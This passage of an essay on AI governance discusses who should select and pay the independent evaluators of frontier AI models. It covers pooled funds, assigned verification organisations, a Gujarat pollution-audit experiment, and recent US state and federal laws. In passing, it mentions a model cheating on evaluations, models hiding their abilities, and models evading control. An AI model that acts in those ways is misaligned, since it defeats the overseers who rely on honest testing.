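Under one proposal, each leading AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending into a fund for evaluators. The proposal estimates that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which it compares to the average audit fee of a large American company. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

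Because the contribution is a share of spending, it grows with the industry, by $50 million for every additional $100 billion spent. A company that spent $200 billion in 2026 would owe $100 million, twice the top of the original range. If the five biggest spenders invested a combined $700 billion that year (a figure assumed for illustration), the fund would receive $350 million, about five times what METR's donors committed in six months. If only half of that spending counted as AI development, it would receive $175 million.

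Evaluators probably couldn't spend $350 million a year well now. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure of about two months between model releases at the leading labs, which would mean around 30 releases a year from five developers. Even at $2 million per release, which is another invented figure and a generous one, evaluations would cost $60 million a year. METR already has more money than it can spend on hiring qualified staff, so a fund this size would have to spend a lot on training evaluators or start with a lower rate.

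Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a charge. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, while the cloud company's spending includes machines that other firms use. Someone would have to decide which data centres count as AI development, and the companies would have a reason to argue for as few as possible. Charging for computing used, whether owned or rented, would treat developers more evenly but require more confidential information.

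Most importantly, the plan would have the fund select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would publish approved methods and criteria for assessors. It would also move assessors to a different company after a set period so that they didn't become too attached to one. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

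Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, could provide the initial funding by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. This would be quick, but contributions would still be voluntary. If five companies contributed equally and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Each company would therefore have less power than an evaluator's only client, but still considerable power. Companies could also decline to join and benefit from the public's greater trust in AI without paying for it.

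The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding for assessors as unfinished work. It also says its members engage assessors at the times and depths the members consider most useful. Even if a fund paid evaluators, companies could still deny them access unless the companies also gave up control over when and how deeply to engage them.

### A separate administrator for compulsory fees

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues set out a compulsory version. They would give the work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated requirements. One public or nonprofit body would decide which organisations qualify and for what kind of work. A fund administrator, housed in that body but governed separately, would collect the fees and assign IVOs to companies. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the administrator.

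The company would pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale based on the complexity of the work. IVOs would then bid by submitting plans that set out their questions, their methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject bids without adequate expertise or security, then compare prices among the rest. If several remained, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't choose a replacement.

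The administrator would pay when the IVO reached agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or delivering the final assessment. It wouldn't need to see the findings, so it would have no reason to reward agreeable ones. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out extra pay for finding more failures. This is sensible because an evaluator paid for each fault could gain by counting trivial ones.

The money would go into five accounts. The main one would pay for evaluations, and three others would pay for shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The fifth, a protected reserve, would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve is especially useful because nobody otherwise has much reason to pay for a second opinion on a report the company likes.

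Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing bodies, including the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies that sell shares to the public. Federal law requires those companies and securities brokers to pay the board's fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget. A law can therefore make an industry pay for oversight without yearly negotiations with each company. But the fees pay for checking the auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own, so the board is a good precedent for collecting money but a poor one for taking the choice of evaluator away from companies.

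The fees that fund American drug review have a similar limit. Since 1992, drug companies have paid for the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results, but they still run or commission the trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer to separating payment from selection. It can require an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay.

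The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution. Separate committees oversee the research and review the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. This arrangement seems well suited to questions that matter to every AI company, such as how to measure whether a model is hiding its abilities. The institute's example is weaker evidence that the arrangement would work for judging a single product, because a car maker has less to lose from a study of air pollution in general than from a report on its own engine.

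Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the design needs several institutions that don't exist yet, including the administrator, bodies to certify evaluators and test their methods, and an authority to settle disputes over access. If the system covered only five frontier developers, running these institutions could cost more than some of the evaluations. The overhead makes more sense if the system also covers the many companies that use AI in schools, hospitals and hiring, as Kalkar and colleagues want.

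### Does changing who selects and pays the auditor work?

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

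The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those from the back-checks.

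Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would let a plant pass without making it look implausibly clean.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that some other difference between the groups produced these results. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, or whether central payment would have worked without the back-checks.

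Central payment would be the easiest part to apply to AI. Random assignment is harder because it requires several qualified evaluators, and for a subject like biological weapons there may be only two or three. Even a draw among three would prevent a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator, provided the developer had no say in who entered the draw.

Back-checks would work best for tests that software can run again. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tasks on a saved copy of the same model and compare scores. For a $300,000 evaluation, this would add about $60,000 if the cost rose in proportion to the number of tasks. Back-checks would work less well for judgements. An honest second team might, for example, count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating differently from METR and get a very different time horizon. A back-check could therefore expose a false record more easily than it could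 expose a convenient choice of method.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest part to copy, because it requires a right answer to compare their results with. An administrator can check a pollution reading, at least approximately, but can't look up the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' ordinary work to check their competence. An administrator could plant known faults in a test system and see which evaluators find them, though an evaluator who is good at finding planted faults might still miss a real one.

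Gujarat's plants also had a reason to act on honest reports, because the state's regulator could punish serious polluters. A better audit of an AI company may have less effect if nobody can require the company to change anything.

### What do current laws require?

American lawmakers have started to require or license outside checks, but they have mostly left the choice of evaluator with the developer. The table shows the position under two state laws and the main federal bill:

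| Law or bill | Status | Who must have an assessment? | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | Nobody | Whoever commissions the work | The assessed company may pay |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer | The developer |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; in committee in September | Very large frontier developers, with a report every six months | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, as the evaluator's client |

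The California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for IVOs. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. It must be free of the company's control and report changes in its funding that bear on its independence. But the law explicitly doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, and it appropriates no money. A company might still want an audit because the law makes it relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit.

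*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit. This requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the audit's result. Neither rule removes an auditor's incentive to be rehired by the same developer.

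The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, a stronger right than most evaluators have now. The developer can still require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but can redact trade secrets and security information if it describes and justifies the redactions. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

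Starting in 2027, developers in Illinois must also pay a fee with a yearly disclosure statement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that these fees support the state's administration of the law. Lawmakers could extend this system to pay auditors through the state, but for now developers will pay their own auditors separately.

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a Commerce Department official to license and oversee IVOs, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two main sponsors. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed IVO "of its choice". The IVO would send its findings to the company and the department at the same time, so the company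 couldn't negotiate over the report before the government saw it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Simultaneous reporting and the threat of losing a licence could discourage the worst evaluators, and both would improve on a private contract. But a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed IVO. Random assignment removed this kind of choice in Gujarat. Lawmakers could remove it here without creating a fund, by having the licensing official assign the IVO and the developer pay.

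Other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five IVOs, and companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil suits. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs are useful. A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

### Objections to paid verification

A pooled fund removes the evaluator's dependence on one client but creates dependence on the fund. If a single administrator assigns most of the work, evaluators have to please it, and anyone with influence over its committee has influence over the whole field. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this risk of capture with fixed terms, recusal rules and outside audits of the fund. They also worry that evaluators and developers' staff think alike about which risks matter, and no payment system can change that.

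In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that some of the same donors support both evaluators and the groups that lobby for mandatory evaluation, so opponents can present a safety law as a way to create customers. Leicht proposes separating the two by making evaluators ordinary businesses that governments or civil society hire. That would answer the objection, but an evaluator that needs customers has its own reason to ask for more mandatory testing. Fathom, the nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model most actively, says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

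**Cost.** *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a small startup might abandon a product if it couldn't afford even a basic audit. At an illustrative price of $300,000, an audit would cost 0.06% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold and 10% for a startup with $3 million in revenue. Current laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting small companies. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's other main sponsor, says in a statement that the bill covers only a handful of companies and not startups.

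Larger companies also have complaints. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the audits and data sharing in an earlier federal draft. A large company has a weak case against the fee but a better one about the staff time an audit takes and the risk of leaks.

Cost will become a more serious objection if lawmakers extend the system to every company that uses AI in ways that pose enough risk, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. A model might need an IVO when used to screen job applicants but wouldn't when used to draft emails.

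Laws that exempt small companies also tend to leave out everyday harm. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a medical chatbot that gave thousands of patients bad advice, one at a time, wouldn't qualify. An evaluation industry built around these definitions could get very good at testing for catastrophes while hospitals and schools still lacked evidence about the products they buy.

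The audits may also be narrow because an Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met its legal duties, which include following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. A company could probably pass by carefully following a modest framework. Under the federal bill, the IVO would also judge whether the framework was adequate, which is harder to do consistently but much more useful.

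Some critics who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence think evaluation takes money and attention away from the campaign for a ban. Leicht, who supports evaluation, warns that if evaluators keep publishing alarming results and companies keep releasing the models anyway, people may learn to ignore the results. Opponents of regulation can then cite each uneventful release as proof that the warnings were exaggerated.

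This could happen with audits too. The Illinois audit provisions give the auditor no power to delay a release, and a company could advertise a completed audit as a reason not to regulate it further. But any rule that forbids dangerous abilities needs somebody to test for them, and lawmakers will find such a rule easier to pass if competent testers already exist. Nobody appears to have measured whether evaluation has helped or hindered stronger laws, and the answer may depend on what happens after a bad result. Leicht suggests that someone turn each set of findings into a clear recommendation, ranging from releasing the model freely to not releasing it at all.

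### Would any of the money reach university research?

Universities could compete for some of it directly. California's definition of an AI auditor includes academic institutions, so a university could apply to become an IVO. But compliance audits don't fit academic careers well. An Illinois auditor might have to read confidential documents in a developer's office without taking notes, and a doctoral student couldn't base a thesis on that work. Hiring committees that give little credit for maintaining a benchmark are unlikely to give more for checking a company's internal controls. The Illinois law also requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety, which favours established evaluators over new university groups.

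Academics' best chance of independent funding is the account Kalkar and colleagues propose for shared methods and new evaluators. It would offer open grants for reusable tests, training and ways to measure evaluators' skill, and everyone could use the results on equal terms. The proposal lists academic labs among the institutions that could check whether methods work. The officials who award these grants would not license IVOs or assign contracts, so a research group could criticise a popular method without risking its paid work.

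Kalkar and colleagues don't say how large this account should be. If the hypothetical $350 million fund spent a tenth of its income this way, it would provide $35 million a year, enough for about 70 three-person university teams at $490,000 per team. The grants would be time-limited, but a fund with a legally guaranteed income could afford to renew them for teams whose tests people use.

Neither state law sets aside money for research. Under both, developers will pay for any audits they get, and a university group that wants to study a medical chatbot or repair an old benchmark will still need a grant.
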